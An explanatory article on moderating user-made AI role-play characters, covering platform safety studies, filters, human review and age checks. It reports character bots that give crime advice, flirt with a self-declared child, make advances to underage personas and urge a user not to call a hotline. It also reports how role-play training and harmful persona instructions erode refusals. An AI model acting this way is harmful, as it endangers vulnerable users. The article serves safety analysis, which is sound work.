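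On all 16 platforms, the safety of answers differed between characters by more than chance would explain, so it did not depend on the model alone. To find out what else mattered, the researchers had another AI model label each character's traits from its public text, then compared each character with the average for its platform.

| Trait of the character | Unsafe answers compared with the platform's average |
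|---|---|
| Sex worker, villain, gang member or adult content creator | More than 15 points higher |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About 13 points higher |
| Enemy of the user | 8 points higher |
| Friend of the user | 4 points lower |
| Child | 10 points lower |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About 10 points lower |

Occupation was the strongest correlate among the demographic traits, and race made almost no difference. Personality and the character's relationship to the user were about as informative as occupation. Villains were, unsurprisingly, nastier than optimists, but Wei and colleagues worry more that criminal characters also gave advice on real fraud and other crimes.

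These differences are smaller than those between platforms. If the averages simply added up, a villain on LoveScape would give unsafe answers to roughly 54% of the questions, and a humble character on Joyland to about 70%. This rough estimate suggests that an operator can improve safety more through its choice of model, training and filters than by deciding which characters to ban.

### How far to trust the 65%

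The questions were written to test chatbots and had nothing to do with fiction, and the researchers picked the harder versions. If someone asks Luca how to launder money and he answers with a menacing boast, the judge may call it unsafe where a reader of thrillers would see ordinary dialogue. Wei and colleagues accept this. They don't want to eliminate every unsafe answer, and say a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth". A single question in a new chat is also very different from a story that has been running for weeks, which might be safer or much less safe.

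The automated judge's mistakes have only a small effect on the average. MD-Judge agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 85% of 500 answers. It erred in both directions, and correcting for this would lower the average to about 63%. Because the researchers did the labelling themselves, this check can't show whether their idea of "unsafe" suits fiction.

I find the comparison with general models harder to interpret. Those models answered without playing a character, so the gap reflects both role-play and each platform's training and filters. The general models also date from 2024 and 2025, and platforms have changed their own models since. The study is good evidence that character platforms were much less guarded than ordinary chatbots when the researchers tested them, but it doesn't give any service's current failure rate.

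### Predicting which characters are less safe

Wei and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify the less safe characters by their traits, popularity and adult label, without talking to them. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of target characters that get flagged. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. In the invented example above, precision is 0.14 and recall is 0.80, so F1 is only 0.24.

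The two scores come from very different tests. Wei and colleagues called a character "unsafer" if its score was at least one standard deviation above the mean and "safer" if it was below the mean. They left out the characters in between. A moderator can't do that, because borderline characters are often the ones that need a decision.

Unsafer characters were also common in the researchers' data, making up about a quarter of the remaining characters if the scores followed a bell curve. A classifier with precision and recall of 0.81 on that mix would wrongly flag about 6% of the safer characters. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of characters break the rules, only about 12% of flags would be correct, which is close to the figure in the invented example.

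Predictions for particular kinds of harm were weaker. The best F1 score for adult content was 0.59. One likely reason is that each character was asked only 50 questions across 16 categories, or about three per category, which leaves very little to learn from. "Safer" is also relative, since the average character in the study failed about two questions in three.

Platforms could probably do better, because they can see the full definitions that the researchers couldn't, as Wei and colleagues noted in their conference slides. Even a mediocre prediction could help an operator decide which characters to test first. Before those characters go public, software could hold a few trial conversations with them, much as the researchers did. Kieserman and colleagues also think platforms will probably have to audit what characters produce as well as what creators write. Trial conversations take computing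 time and delay publication, so an operator might reserve them for characters that score badly or start to attract a large audience.

A platform could also show a prediction to the creator. Someone who writes a cruel duke may want cruelty but not know that the model will also offer tips on fraud. Wei and colleagues suggest showing creators this kind of feedback while they are still writing.

### Adult labels and warnings

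An adult label lets an operator keep a character without showing it to everyone. Most of the platforms that Wei and colleagues studied let users hide adult characters from their listings. But the absence of a label doesn't reliably keep sex out of a chat. Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed an average of 46% of the adult-content questions.

The adult label was also linked to other risks. On every platform that had both adult and other characters, the adult ones gave more unsafe answers overall, and the difference was significant on five platforms, including JanitorAI and SpicyChat. The researchers suggest that training or instructing a model to write sex scenes may accidentally weaken its other limits. An adult who agrees to sex scenes by choosing an erotic character hasn't also asked for advice on committing crimes.

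Wei and colleagues want warnings to name the specific risk, such as toxic language or defamation, instead of the usual notice that everything an AI says is fiction. They cite research suggesting that generic trigger warnings may not reduce distress and can make people more anxious beforehand. Specific warnings would depend on the weaker predictions for each category, so many would be wrong. A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken ban, because the creator of a gentle character may lose some readers, but the character stays available and the creator can ask for a correction.

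In their slides, the researchers go further and argue that users should choose their own level of safety. In their example, a user tells a sharp-tongued character called Asuka that they feel suicidal. A standard refusal ruins the character, while an insulting reply suits her but could be very dangerous. Letting users choose seems right for swearing, gore and cruelty between fictional people. It works poorly in the Asuka case, because someone who picked a rude character last month wasn't deciding how she should respond to a crisis.

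### Search and recommendation

An operator can also leave a character online but stop promoting it in search results, lists and emails. This is easy to reverse if the decision was wrong. People who already have the link can still reach the character, and Lee and Joseph mention a searchable index of Character.AI characters run by outsiders. Creators may not know their character has been hidden. Some Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study asked one another about "shadowbanning", which means hiding someone's work without telling them.

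Character.AI has itself promoted a character based on a school shooting. In early 2025, Dupré's *Character.AI Says It's Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* described an email sent to an account registered to a 14-year-old. The email announced a message from "Vladislav Ribnikar", the name of the Belgrade school where a pupil murdered ten people in 2023. The character's opening message placed the user in a class with the killer and listed the first names of girls he had killed. Dupré had briefly tried the character for an earlier article, and the email invited the supposed child back. By then the character had hundreds of thousands of chats.

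A sensible rule would be for platforms to promote no character until a person has read it. This would be less work than it sounds because use is concentrated in a small number of characters. At two minutes each, one reviewer could read all 1,468 popular characters in Kieserman and colleagues' sample in about 49 hours. New creators would wait longer for an audience, which is a drawback on a site where people publish to find one. I still think this is a better use of reviewers' time than working through a million flags in the order they arrive.

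### Reports and removal

User reports can catch problems that don't appear in a character's definition, because the people who send them have seen what the character says. But reports work badly when a character's audience likes it. Users who seek out a romance with a school shooter are unlikely to report him, and most other people never see the conversation.

Bereaved parents have found characters based on their dead children. Jennifer Crecente's father learned from a Google Alert that a character was using his murdered daughter's name and picture, according to Futurism. Nolan (2025), in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*, reported that Sewell Setzer's mother found characters based on him on the platform she was already suing over his death. Bereaved parents shouldn't have to find such characters, especially when a platform could search for the same names itself.

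Journalists found many of the rest. Futurism also reported characters that promoted eating disorders and paedophilia. When Futurism published its investigation of school shooter characters in December 2024, Character.AI deleted the ones its reporters had named in an email. The following month, Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) reported that the company had removed the chatbots. Dupré found many similar ones still online more than a month after the company was told about the problem, and Futurism still found new examples with a keyword search in March 2026.

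In October 2025, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism flagged a Character.AI character called "Bestie Epstein", modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had already logged more than 3,000 conversations. According to Fortune, the character kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI took it down. Months later, Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* described an Epstein-themed story on the site.

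Character.AI told the Bureau that it invests "tremendous resources" in safety, but reporters write about the characters they find, and nobody outside the company can count the ones it removed without being asked. Kieserman and colleagues' data offer only a hint. Of 3,392 characters they drew at random, 65 had become inactive by the time they went back for the full text, but the researchers don't say whether the company or the creators had taken them down.

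The repeated discoveries show that the company failed to follow up. After removing one character based on a killer, a moderator can search for the killer's name, the picture and near-copies of the greeting in minutes. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, calls the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive", which seems fair on this evidence.

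### Penalties for creators

Removing a character doesn't stop its creator from publishing another. After Dupré asked about the Ribnikar character, Character.AI deactivated it but left the creator's profile online, with more characters based on the same massacre. In March 2026 Futurism found one account with 24 characters based on real mass killers. Checking the creator's other characters is an obvious next step after a serious violation, and it would have exposed both accounts.

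An operator can warn a creator, suspend their publishing rights or ban them. A ban is quick and affects persistent offenders most, although they may come back under a new name. It can also remove a lot of harmless work, since an active creator may have many characters online, and other users may be in the middle of stories with any of them.

Penalties should therefore depend on what the creator wrote. Whoever published characters of 24 killers under the killers' real names knew what they were making. The creator of "Angel to Dead" may have wanted to comfort people and could not have known that the model would argue with someone who asked for a hotline. Character.AI would have been right to remove that character at once but would have had little reason to punish its creator.

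## Moderating private conversations with characters

Luca Ferrante, the mafia boss, can pass every check before publication and still, two hundred messages into a conversation, say something his creator never wrote. To prevent that, an operator has to act during the conversation, and large services combine several methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes most of them in its account of how Meta develops the models behind user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

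| Layer | What it does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | Makes some replies less likely | A refusal, or a villain who turns kind |
| Operator's instructions | Tell the model how to play every character | A change of subject, or a character who no longer fits his description |
| Filter on the user's messages | Stops a message before the model receives it | An error or a warning |
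| Filter on replies | Blocks or removes what the model wrote | A reply that stops halfway or disappears |
| Crisis notice | Offers a helpline when the user's words suggest danger | A pop-up outside the story |
| Human review | Lets a person read part of the chat | Usually nothing, unless a warning or ban follows |

Users often can't tell which part of the system shaped a character's reply. If Luca unlocks the door and apologises, the cause could be the model's training, a hidden instruction or chance. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that people who got bland, cheerful stories from AI writing tools blamed moderation. The researchers attribute the blandness mainly to how companies train the models, in which case loosening a filter wouldn't fix it.

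### Training a model that has to play villains

Companies usually train a model first to imitate good replies, then to favour whichever of two replies people or another model preferred. Meta included safety examples in both stages. This training makes unsafe replies less likely in every conversation, so it still helps when a filter misses something.

Retraining can make a large difference. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users* reports that a new version of GPT-5 gave the replies OpenAI wanted in 91% of test conversations about suicide, up from 77%. But GPT-5 is a general assistant that nobody wants to be frightening, while Luca's users want him to be. One young Character.AI user, quoted in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, asked the company to "please make villain bots actually evil" because too many of them refused to murder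 anyone.

There is some experimental support for this complaint. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean was among the most virtuous and Joffrey Baratheon among the villains. The researchers told each model that it was an expert actor and had it continue a scene. Another model then looked for lines that didn't fit the character and gave each a penalty from 1 to 5. The final score was

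S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the penalties, M is the largest penalty and T is the number of times the character spoke. A character who spoke six times and received penalties of 2 and 3 would score 3.1.

The average score was 3.21 for the most virtuous characters, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between flawed good people and egoists, who are selfish but don't set out to harm anyone. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often wrote crude aggression instead. Luca, who pockets your phone and posts a guard at the door, is supposed to be controlling, so a model that made him shout instead would portray him poorly.

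The comparison can't show that safety training is the cause, because villains may simply be harder to write. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They tested a model on scenes with three characters before and after preference training, the second of the two training steps. The score gap between scenes with mostly moral casts and scenes with mostly immoral ones grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The immoral scenes still improved overall, from 15.4 to 17.8, but their score for staying true to the characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while the same score rose slightly in the moral scenes. This is what one would expect if the training had discouraged the model from portraying bad behavior, but it isn't conclusive, because preference training teaches much more than safety and a model did the scoring.

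Training a model for role-play can also make it less safe. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained a small Llama model separately on each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests. After the role-play training, the average refusal rate fell to 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters. Even a model playing Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, could go along with a harmful request in his usual playful tone.

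The damage to safety varies between models. In a further test with ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, ordinary role-play training cut refusals by 22 percentage points in the Llama model, 13 in a Qwen model and 7 in a Gemma model. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that role-play examples usually weaken safety but sometimes strengthen it in Mistral and Qwen2 models. Safety held up better when the training examples included statements that the speaker was a language model. This remedy is a poor fit for character platforms because users complain when characters break role.

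Zhao and colleagues offer a different remedy, which they call SaRFT. It gives each training example two scores. One measures how much more likely the model is to produce the example's answer once it has the character's profile, and the other repeats the measurement with unsafe instructions added. Both use the same formula:

score = log (probability with the added text ÷ probability without it)

An example counts as risky if the unsafe instructions raise the probability more than the profile alone does. Training then minimises L = L₁ + λL₂, where L₁ is the error in learning the role, L₂ measures the model's drift from its original behaviour on the risky examples, and λ is the weight given to that drift.

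With this method, the Llama model refused 87% of the harmful requests, compared with 95% before any role-play training and 73% after ordinary role-play training. The method therefore restored about two thirds of the refusals lost in ordinary training. The model's role-play score was about the same as with ordinary training, although that score only measures how far the wording overlaps with reference answers. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead trains a safe role into the model, so that role-play becomes part of the defence.

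The SaRFT results give some reason to think that training can produce a Luca who threatens a rival but won't explain how to launder real money. If a platform loosens a model's limits for drama and the model then gives advice on fraud, the platform may have used a cruder method than necessary.

### Instructions the user never sees

Operators can also give the model their own instructions, which Meta's system places ahead of the character's. An operator might tell the model to avoid graphic sex, or to stop playing the character if a user seems to be in danger. Changing an instruction takes minutes, far less time than retraining the model, so it is a natural first response to a new problem.

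Harmful instructions seem to affect a model more than good ones do. When Zhao and colleagues added unsafe guidelines to the text given to their Llama model, refusals on one test fell from 91% to 63%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* cites early studies in which negative personas made models much more toxic, while positive ones gave only limited protection. If the same is true on character platforms, a creator's description of a cruel duke may outweigh the operator's instruction to keep him civil. Operators would be unwise to rely on instructions for anything serious.

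General instructions can also spoil a character without anyone noticing the cause. An instruction to be supportive applies to a mafia boss as much as to a piano teacher. The creator of Luca, the mafia boss, will see that he has become too gentle and rewrite his description, but this may make no difference.

### Filters on messages and replies

Meta's filters automatically reject users' messages and models' replies classed as unsafe. In December 2024, Character.AI announced classifiers for both sides of the conversation and limits on users' ability to edit a character's replies, according to Dataconomy's *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations* (2024). Editing matters because a user who rewrites a character's last line can make the character appear to have agreed to something, and the model will continue from there.

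The same kind of filter can be stricter for some users than for others. Protect Young Eyes, a site that reviews apps for parents, quotes Character.AI as saying that its model for under-18s has "additional and more conservative classifiers" than the adult one. An operator can also set a different threshold for each kind of harm, but it has to pay for every check. The United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* says that an earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filter system, added 23% to computing costs.

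Because a filter judges every message, even a low error rate adds up over a long story. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, a harmless conversation of 200 messages has about a 63% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The chance is below 10% for a conversation of 20 messages and above 99% for one of 1,000, so the platform's most devoted writers are the most likely to be interrupted.

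The next table compares this strict setting with a looser one, on an invented platform where one message in a thousand breaks the rules.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages wrongly blocked | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmless 200-message chats interrupted | 63% | 10% |
| Forbidden messages caught | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong blocks per million messages | 4,995 | 500 |
| Forbidden messages let through per million | 100 | 400 |

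Switching to the loose setting avoids wrongly blocking about 15 messages for each additional forbidden message it lets through. That trade-off is worthwhile for gore but not for replies that encourage suicide.

Harmful conversations often contain several forbidden messages, so even a loose filter has several chances to catch one. A filter that catches 60% of forbidden replies has a 99% chance of catching at least one in a conversation that contains five. This helps when a character keeps pressing a user for sex, but not when a single reply causes the harm.

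These figures hold only if errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. A filter that mistakes surgery for torture will repeatedly interrupt conversations with the ship's surgeon Tobias Wren but not piano lessons. Fewer than 63% of conversations would then be affected, but some would become unplayable. Missed messages would cluster too. If a filter can't recognize talk of suicide when it is voiced through a wounded sailor, it may miss all five replies.

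An error rate of 0.5% is plausible. UNU gives a false positive rate of 0.38% for the earlier Constitutional Classifiers in real use. At that rate, the filter would interrupt about 53% of harmless 200-message conversations if the errors were independent. It wasn't built for role-play, where users often write about knives and kidnappings, so its false positive rate there may well be higher than the rate measured on ordinary requests.

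Operators can also make each mistake less disruptive for users. When a filter blocks a character's reply, the software can discard it and generate another before the user sees anything. Blocking a user's message is worse, because the user has already written it and has to guess which word to change.

### What users learn from a block

Gao and colleagues studied how companies describe moderation and how users experience it. They read the policies of 14 AI tools for text and images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney, but left out Character.AI because role-play might call for a different policy. Seven policies mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review. Twelve made users responsible for the output, and 13 disclaimed any guarantee about it. Only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not for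 text lost to moderation.

The researchers then analysed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about creative work with six of these tools. Moderation stopped malicious requests on all six, and some users were grateful for that, but the complaints were more varied than the praise.

| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Ignores the context of fiction or art | 6 |
| Blocks harmless requests | 5 |
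| Treats similar requests differently | 5 |
| Gives no clear explanation | 5 |
| Has unclear rules | 3 |
| Handles appeals badly | 3 |

The team found the posts by searching for words such as "censor" and "ban", so the table shows which problems exist but not how often they occur. People who review apps care about these problems too, not just Reddit users. AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, used a model to sort 1,035,342 reviews of 171 apps and then read 762 of them closely. They named the balance between moderation and creative freedom as one of three main challenges.

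Some of the blocks in Gao and colleagues' study were absurd. An image tool rejected "headshot" in a request for a portrait, apparently because the word can also mean a shooting. Another tool allowed a wedding scene between the superheroes Nightwing and Starfire but not one between Batman and Catwoman. One user worried about triggering arbitrary warnings and eventually stopped trying ideas, which a company would miss if it counted only blocked requests.

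Asking the model why a filter removed something doesn't help much. When a filter censored one of four pencil sketches of foxes, ChatGPT said it didn't know why. In other cases it apparently made up a reason, since the model often has no access to the filter's decision. Characters make this worse because they may answer as part of the story. If a filter deletes an amputation scene and the user asks the character Wren what happened, he may say that the ship's lamp went out. The operator's software should give the reason outside the story and name the rule. This would help some people rephrase forbidden requests, but it would also spare honest users from repeatedly rewriting a harmless message.

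### Crisis notices

A crisis notice shows the user where to find help without changing the story. In December 2024, Character.AI said it would display a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline in certain cases where it detected references to suicide or self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). When Futurism tested suicide-themed characters, the pop-up rarely appeared, even after reporters said explicitly and urgently that they were suicidal. Weeks later, the pop-up's reliability had hardly improved.

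That failure is hard to excuse, because an open declaration is the easiest case for a detector, with no sailor or metaphor to interpret. A mistaken notice also does far less harm than a mistaken block, because the user can close it and carry on. The operator can therefore use a sensitive setting, but not too sensitive, since people who see the same notice every evening will learn to dismiss it.

Even a working notice may not be enough. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* points out that little evidence supports the common practice of blocking a conversation and showing a generic helpline number, and that some users deliberately get round it. A helpline number also does little good if the character then begs the user not to call, as one Character.AI "angel" did when a reporter asked for a hotline. When a platform shows the notice, it should therefore also change the model's input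 so that the character supports the advice or stops speaking.

### When a person reads the chat

Human reviewers can understand a story in ways that filters can't, but they have to read it. At Meta, hired annotators see the character's description, the conversation history and the latest replies, and judge whether the replies are engaging, repetitive or needlessly unhelpful. Some of these conversations come from real users, though Nie and colleagues say that software first filters the data for safety and removes identifying information. A stranger may therefore read a user's private chat even if the user hasn't broken any rule.

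Removing names from private character chats offers limited protection. A role-play about a breakup, an illness or a particular English teacher can identify someone through its plot. It can also be more revealing than a search history, since people use characters to say what they wouldn't tell anyone they know. To judge a line fairly, a reviewer needs to read the pages before it, which intrudes further on the user's privacy.

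A filter's threshold determines how many innocent people have their private messages read. At the strict setting in the invented example, the filter flags 5,895 messages per million, of which 900 break a rule. If reviewers read every flagged message, about 85% would be harmless. At the loose setting, they would read 1,100 messages per million, and slightly under half would be harmless. An operator could limit the intrusion further by reserving human review for the most serious categories and for appeals, where the user has asked for a review.

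### Why long role-play is hard to judge

Suppose a user writes to Wren, "I don't want to wake up tomorrow." If Wren plans to amputate the user's leg at dawn in the story, this is a good line for a frightened sailor. If the user mentioned forty messages ago that they had failed their exams and couldn't face their parents, they may mean it. Both may be true, since people often choose a story because it resembles their own trouble. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart.

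Giving the filter more of the conversation should help. According to UNU, the earlier Constitutional Classifiers examined messages and replies separately, so they missed problems that only the full conversation revealed. But longer inputs take more computation to check, and the decisive remark may have come weeks earlier. Extra context can also mislead the filter. After three hundred messages about misery aboard a ship, a user's real distress can look like part of the story.

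Ordinary words can become harmful depending on who says them to whom. "Come and sit with me" is usually harmless, but it may be an advance when an adult character says it to a user's 16-year-old persona in a flirtatious scene. A word list will not catch this, but it could flag a harmless fantasy scene in which a dragon burns a village, because the scene uses many of the words a violence filter looks for.

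### Dragons, slapstick and foster fathers

In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Annabel Blake, Marcus Carter and Eduardo Velloso of the University of Sydney found both kinds of mistake among young people on Character.AI's official Discord server, a large chat forum. The paper analyses introductions by 4,172 users. Half gave their age as 13 to 17, about 17% said they were adults, and a third didn't say. Of the under-18s, 59% had created at least one character, so many of those affected by the filters were also writers.

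Their filters blocked fantasy violence, such as a dragon attacking a village, and slapstick, such as punching or vomiting. Some of these users played *Call of Duty* and watched the violent cartoon series *Demon Slayer*, and couldn't see why a typed punch was worse. A 13-year-old who liked mafia boss characters wanted to be able to hit them before a warning appeared. Another user wanted to describe scars and wounds. A few users asked for much bloodier content, which a company could reasonably refuse to a child.

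Adult characters made romantic or sexual advances to underage personas. One user wrote a scene in which a 16-year-old girl went to her foster father for comfort, and the foster father repeatedly tried to touch her. Another wanted stories about siblings, but the characters kept insisting that the user's persona was adopted so that a romance could begin. Users had tried to prevent this by writing down who everyone was, but the characters still turned to romance.

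The evidence is narrower than the figure of 4,172 suggests. The introductions give ages and favourite characters, while the accounts of how young people used the service rest largely on 148 posts by under-18s in other channels. Nobody could verify the posters' ages or see their chats, and people who post on a company's forum are keener than most users and probably more annoyed. The posts date mainly from December 2024 to March 2025, before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. Although they can't show how often either mistake happened, they show that a service can make both at once, so making all its filters stricter or looser would fix one and worsen the other.

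### Judging what the user is trying to do

Blake and colleagues propose that platforms judge users' intent instead of the words they type. They describe three intents. In restoration, a user wants comfort or relief. In exploration, a user wants to invent things, test limits or enjoy being wicked in a story. In transformation, a user wants to work through a difficult experience or try out an identity. The same brooding character could serve a horror story or help someone think about a real family, yet current systems would block both conversations or allow both.

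The proposal identifies a real fault in word-based filters, but the researchers didn't build or test a system that recognises intent. They ask how such a system could reliably tell healthy boundary-testing from worrying behaviour when a young person may switch between them in a single conversation, but they don't answer it.

The simplest method is to ask the user. Before a story begins, the user could choose adventure, comfort or dark drama, and the software could ask again if the tone changed. Anyone who wants forbidden material can say it's for a story, and a person in distress may say they're fine. The harm from a false answer depends on what it unlocks. An adult service can tolerate showing some gore to someone who falsely claims to be writing horror, but the same claim shouldn't unlock instructions for a real crime.

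A model could instead infer intent from the conversation. Blake and colleagues give reason for caution, citing an earlier analysis in which Anthropic's classifiers often mislabelled Dungeons & Dragons games as harmful, though such games are plainly fictional. Better models may be more accurate, but they would have to follow a user's moods over weeks to notice a change. This would create a psychological record of someone who came to talk to a fictional character, and the operator would need to protect it accordingly.

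Knowing the user's intent also wouldn't have stopped the foster father, because the user wanted comfort and the character broke the rules. The text already showed that she was 16, that he was her foster father, and that the scene wasn't a romance. Checking a reply against such facts is much easier than inferring intent, and training can improve it. Across successive versions of Meta's character models, the share of replies that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, although Meta measured this on its own test prompts and the instructions covered far more than safety.

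Intent therefore matters in fewer cases than the proposal implies. A platform can allow the dragon whatever the user's motive, and it should stop an adult character's advance to a child persona even if the user invited it. Cases like the sailor's dread of tomorrow are harder, because the right response depends on whether the words are also true of the user. The software could pause the story and ask whether the user is speaking for the sailor or for themselves. If they are speaking only for the sailor, they can say so and continue the story.

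## Separating minors from adults

A service can keep 14-year-olds away from Luca Ferrante, the mafia boss, only if it knows which of its users are 14. It also has to decide what those users may do instead. The two decisions are linked because the harm of misjudging someone's age depends on what that person loses as a result.

### What minors may do

Operators have four main options.

| Option | Example | What an adult misjudged as a minor loses |
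|---|---|---|
| One mild service for everyone | Character.AI before it had a teen model | Nothing, since age makes no difference |
| A restricted model for teenagers | ChatGPT for Teens | Franker replies |
| No open-ended chat for minors | Character.AI since November 2025 | All conversation with characters |
| No minors at all | Claude | The account, until a check restores it |

A service that keeps all its fiction suitable for a 13-year-old needs no age checks, so it doesn't have to collect images of users' faces or passports, but adults can't get anything more mature. Many companion services instead admit only adults, at least officially. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company asks people to confirm that they are 18 when they open an account, and later disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. An adult whose account is disabled can get it back by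 passing a check with Yoti, an outside verification company.

The other two options need the same age checks but reflect different views of the danger. Operators that build a restricted model assume the danger comes from what characters say, so a milder Luca would be safe. Those that end open-ended chat think the conversation itself is dangerous, because a teenager can become attached to a gentle character as easily as to a cruel one.

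### Ways to establish age

| Method | What the user gives up | Cost to the operator | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A date of birth | Almost nothing | A child types a different year |
| Inference from behaviour | Some privacy, since software studies their activity | Building and running a model | It mistakes taste for age |
| Facial estimate | A selfie or short video | Usually a fee to an outside company | Faces just above and below 18 look alike |
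| Document or payment card | Identity or card details | Usually a fee to an outside company | Some adults have neither, and a child can borrow a parent's |
| App-store signal | An age bracket from the phone's account | Little, if the store supplies it | It doesn't cover websites, and families share devices |

Character.AI long relied on users to state their own age. Its minimum age is 13, or 16 in the European Union. Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, found that anyone could register as a 13- to 17-year-old without proof. When the company announced its ban on teen chat, under 10% of its users said they were minors, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a repost of a news report. The true share was probably higher, because children have more reason than adults to lie about their age.

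Character.AI built its own model to infer users' ages from the kinds of characters they choose, along with other data from the site and from third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a repost of a report by The Verge. Character choice is an uncertain guide to age, partly because many popular characters have a school setting. The model may classify a 30-year-old who loves school anime as a minor, or a 15-year-old who prefers Luca as an adult. It also needs some user history, which a new account doesn't have.

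Character.AI combines inference with the more intrusive checks. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, the company moves a user to the restricted service as soon as its model predicts that they are under 18. To leave it, the user sends a selfie to Persona, an outside company, which asks for an identity document only if the selfie doesn't settle their age. Character.AI says it never sees the documents, and PiunikaWeb reports that Persona keeps them for a week. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a similar arrangement, also with Persona.

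A document check can reveal little about the user. Discord, the chat service, accepts a passport stored in Google Wallet and receives only the user's age group and the country that issued the passport. This design suits a character platform better than one that collects names, because the platform only needs to confirm that a user is an adult. People will be especially reluctant to attach their names to accounts full of private role-play.

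Users who refuse an age check also lose more on some services than on others. Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ* says that people who don't verify keep their friends, messages and voice chat, and lose only age-restricted areas and control over some safety settings. A Character.AI user who is flagged and refuses to verify loses the conversations they came to the service for.

### Adults misjudged as minors

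Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 10% of them belong to minors. Its system identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| All accounts | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a hypothetical age-detection system that correctly identifies 95% of adults, one in three accounts flagged as minors' still belongs to an adult. The example uses invented error rates but a realistic share of minors. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, 2.1 million of Character.AI's more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors.

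A more sensitive setting might identify 95% of minors and wrongly flag 10% of adults as minors. It would catch 5,000 more minors and flag 45,000 more adults, or nine adults for each additional minor. That may be acceptable if adults can correct the mistake in a minute with a selfie, but it is much harder to defend if they have to write to customer support and wait.

The share of flags that are wrong also rises as a ban succeeds. If most minors leave and only 2% of accounts still belong to them, the same system flags 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three in four flags are wrong. An operator could easily conclude from the resulting complaints that its software had got worse.

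A selfie check corrects many of these errors but adds others. In the original example, if it wrongly passes 5% of the flagged minors, 4,500 of them return to adult chat, along with the 10,000 the system missed. If one in ten flagged adults refuses to show their face, 4,500 adults lose a service they were entitled to use.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post was likely to be aged 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model found 74% of those that belonged in the teenage group, and the published scores imply that it wrongly included about 1.6% of the rest. On the invented platform, those rates would flag 74,000 minors and about 14,400 adults. Only one flag in six would be wrong, but 26,000 minors would go undetected. Nobody verified the posters' ages, and a post about exams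 and strict parents reveals more about its writer's age than a scene aboard Tobias Wren's ship, so a platform might do worse.

On 25 November 2025, the day the ban took full effect, PiunikaWeb reported that Character.AI's system had wrongly flagged some adults as minors and that they could not verify their age with an identity document. The company told them to file support tickets.

### Character.AI's teen model

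Character.AI first tried the restricted model. In December 2024 it announced a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters and no romance. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that parental controls would follow in early 2025, showing parents how much time a child spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most.

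Such a report could show a parent that their daughter spent nine hours with a character called "Boyfriend", but not what the character said. Leaving out the conversations protects her privacy, but the parent has to guess whether they were a harmless romance or something worse. If she had registered as an adult, the teen settings wouldn't apply to her.

The stricter model also didn't stop adult characters from making advances to underage personas. Young users complained about this on the company's Discord server over the following months.

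### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune reported that the company initially limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. The first limit was well above the average user's 80 minutes a day, so it would mainly have affected heavy users, who had 27 days to stop using open-ended chat.

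The company said it was responding partly to questions from regulators, and it was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users. According to a Mashable report reposted by ccstartup, Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, cited unanswered questions about how long-term chatbot use affects teenagers and OpenAI's admission that long conversations can become unpredictable. He added that a backlash wouldn't change the decision.

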